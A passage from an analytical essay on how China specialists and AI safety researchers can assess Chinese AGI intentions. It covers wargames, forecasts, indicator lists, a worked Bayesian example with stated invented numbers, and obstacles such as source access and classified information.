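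The teams had held 14 rounds by then. They kept the early ones private so that people could speak freely, so outsiders can judge them mainly by the glossaries and by the memories of participants, who have reason to remember them kindly. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said they were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed human control of nuclear launch decisions. The teams had also agreed on this principle, but that doesn't show that their dialogue caused the leaders' agreement.

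In most other exercises, someone has to imagine what China would do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and a facilitator then works out what happens.

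People playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly to get computing power. But most players came from circles interested in AI risk, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and the facilitators couldn't tell whether confident players were more accurate. The results are therefore better evidence of what people worried about AI expect from China than of what China would do. No team in any role chose to delay its most advanced system over imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. This finding depends less on players' knowledge of China.

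RAND, an American research organisation, used a scenario closer to the dispute over Chinese intentions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players advised the US president after receiving invented intelligence that the Communist Party had approved a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months. Their advice depended on how they defined AGI and whether they thought reaching it first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold China back, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the US lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. The exercise exposed these assumptions well, but it couldn't test whether the Party would approve such a project, because the players started from reports that it had.

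RAND has also gathered a wide range of people. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the series, describes ten sessions on an AI-designed virus with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. In the Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 exercise, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players, including some in the role of China, received ambiguous intelligence about a loss of control at a lab and a possible Chinese AGI.

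In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise called *Red Kraken* in which an AI agent replaced the human player on the Chinese side. Members of Congress played the US government against the agent, which was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent probably knew more about past operations than most human players would. But documented operations are only the ones that somebody detected, and doctrine is a poor guide to how leaders would react to something new. A China specialist could have helped by reviewing each of the agent's moves and marking those that Chinese officials would be unlikely to make.

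### Forecasts and indicator lists

Forecasting makes people commit to an answer before they know the outcome. The forecasting site Metaculus has a series of 45 questions on Chinese AI labs and policy, called *AI in China*. One of them, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), attracted 136 forecasters. They gave it an 83% chance, and it resolved as "yes" in May 2024, a year after it opened. One correct forecast can't show that a group is well calibrated. The result also depends on what counts as a frontier lab, because many observers thought Chinese labs were still well behind at that time. The published record doesn't show how many of the forecasters knew much about China.

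Choosing questions is often harder than answering them. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters, and drew up 75 questions about AI risk, looking for events that would substantially change an expert's forecast. China specialists and AI safety researchers could use the same procedure to agree on an indicator list, a set of signs they will watch for.

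Such a list could start with the signs that ChinaTalk, Garrison and Kyle Chan proposed or used in the debate over China's intentions. A useful list also includes other possible explanations for each sign.

| Sign that leaders have prioritised AGI | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| A national plan mentions 通用人工智能 | The drafters mean more versatile AI, or want research without urgency |
| The state pools several companies' chips | It wants cheaper computing for industry or the military |
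| China buys every advanced chip it can get | Ordinary AI services need more computing power |
| Labs must stop releasing their best models openly | Officials fear hackers, or want to keep commercial secrets |

Written scenarios can supply more specific signs. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios for how China might respond to a model as dangerous as Claude Mythos, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang hints in a speech that labs should share such models with ministries and large companies before release. In another, regulators start checking models for hacking ability as well as political content. Readers can compare both with what Beijing does.

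Analysts can also plan for several outcomes without deciding which is most likely. CNAS (2026) considers how far China is pursuing AGI, then examines the choices governments would face at each stage, from neither country having AGI to both having it. Someone who doubts that Beijing is pursuing AGI can still use the later parts.

### One claim worked through

Suppose a China specialist and an AI safety researcher want to assess the claim "China's leaders have decided to prioritise AGI". They first define its terms. "China's leaders" means the Politburo, so a city's subsidy or a founder's ambition doesn't count. "AGI" has its usual English sense, not the looser "general-purpose AI". "Prioritise" means putting it ahead of most other technology goals. They leave spending and chips out of the definition so that they can use them to test the claim without circular reasoning.

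They then agree on two signs. Before looking for either, they write down how likely each would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The numbers here are invented for illustration. They start by giving the claim a 20% chance.

The first sign is a mention of AGI in a national plan. They think a mention would be 90% likely if the claim were true, but 60% likely even if it were false, since plans mention many technologies. If they find one, the claim's probability becomes

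(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%.

The second sign is a centralised national compute project. They estimate a 50% chance of finding one if the claim is true, and 5% if it is false. Finding one would raise the claim's probability from 27% to about 79%, while searching and finding nothing would lower it to about 16%.

The compute project is clearly the better sign to look for, but on these numbers they have only about a 17% chance of finding one. A small drop in their estimate is much more likely than a large rise. The plan would have been more informative if it hadn't mentioned AGI, because the probability of the claim would then have fallen from 20% to about 6%.

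Now suppose the two analysts disagree. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Start | After a mention | Then project found | Then no project found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 27% | 79% | 16% |
| Higher starting estimate | 50% | 60% | 94% | 44% |
| A mention is only 20% likely if the claim is false | 20% | 53% | 92% | 37% |
| A real project is only 20% likely to be discovered | 20% | 27% | 60% | 24% |

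If one analyst ends at 16% and the other at 44% because they started at different points, arguing about the plan's wording won't resolve their disagreement. They need to compare their reasons for the starting estimates, such as how often the Party has made an uncertain technology a national priority. If they end at 16% and 37% because they weigh the mention differently, they can check how many technologies earlier plans named with little result, which the China specialist is better placed to do. The AI safety researcher is better placed to estimate how many chips a serious AGI project would need, and so what signs of it would be visible from outside.

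The last row shows the effect of secrecy. If China could probably hide the project, failing to find it barely lowers the estimate. Someone who thinks a real project could never be discovered learns nothing from a search that finds none. They should say so before the search, because otherwise they can use secrecy to explain away any result they dislike.

Treating related signs as independent causes a different error. If five provinces copy the phrase about AGI from the national plan, an analyst who counted each mention as independent evidence would raise their estimate from 20% to about 65%, even though all five came from a single decision in Beijing. The five documents should count as little more than one, unless a province has added its own money or deadline.

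The calculation is also useless if people use words differently. An analyst who takes 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI may sensibly start at 80%, because China's leaders plainly want more versatile AI, but that is the probability of a different claim. Labs don't always use the American terms, so for a claim about them, the chance of a mention if the claim is true may be much lower than 90%, and analysts would learn much less from finding no mention.

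The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI and there is no known national project, so the actual evidence resembles the case that gives 16%. But 16% isn't a real estimate, because other analysts could defend quite different inputs. Writing the inputs down at least lets them see which one they disagree about.

### What gets in the way

All these methods need sources, and Chinese sources are becoming harder to reach. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut off many foreign institutions from part of its collection. The volunteers who made the reading list couldn't archive several Chinese pages, including a government think tank's white paper on computing power. They also couldn't link to WeChat accounts, so readers have to search for them by name. Teams can lose fewer sources by saving a dated copy of each original as soon as they find it. But some documents may disappear before a team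 finds them, and if the sensitive ones disappear first, the surviving record will make Chinese debates look calmer than they are.

Chinese contacts take risks that their foreign colleagues don't. The authorities suspended Lao Dongyan's account over remarks about surveillance, and a scholar can't be sure which subject will become sensitive next. Foreign researchers therefore leave out names, which protects people but stops readers from checking what they said. They could still publish how many people they spoke to, at what kinds of institution and in which month. Even those details could identify someone when only three people in Beijing work on a subject. Politics also affects contacts' willingness to talk. Xiao Qian said the dialogue with Brookings became more difficult whenever more sanctions came out.

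Classified information divides the experts on the American side. An official with access to intelligence may know whether a national compute project exists but can't tell the others in the room. Former officials such as Kahl, once an under secretary of defense, can share their judgement but not classified documents. When one sounds confident, an outsider can't tell whether that comes from secret evidence or long experience. Teams can ask cleared participants which public signs they would watch, though even the choice of sign could reveal classified information.

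Funders influence which questions people study together. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, opened the 2025 public discussion by pleading that military AI do "no harm to citizens", just after Kahl had stressed that Brookings was independent and that the speakers' views were their own. There is no sign that Forrest influenced the findings, but a funder who cares about war will support different meetings from one who fears recursive self-improvement. The same applies to AI safety donors, who pay for much of the work at GovAI and elsewhere.

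The hardest shortage to fix is of people trained in both fields, and the acknowledgements in their work show how few there are. Guest supervised Duff's study, and Qian and Karson Elmgren commented on it. Guest and Jason Zhou commented on the reading list, and Zhou also commented on Qian's essay. Singer mentored Qian and has written with Guest and Elmgren. They are obvious people to ask, but agreement among their publications is not fully independent confirmation. A reviewer from outside the circle, such as an engineer at a Chinese company or a specialist in industrial policy who has no interest in AGI, would be more likely to notice an assumption they all share.
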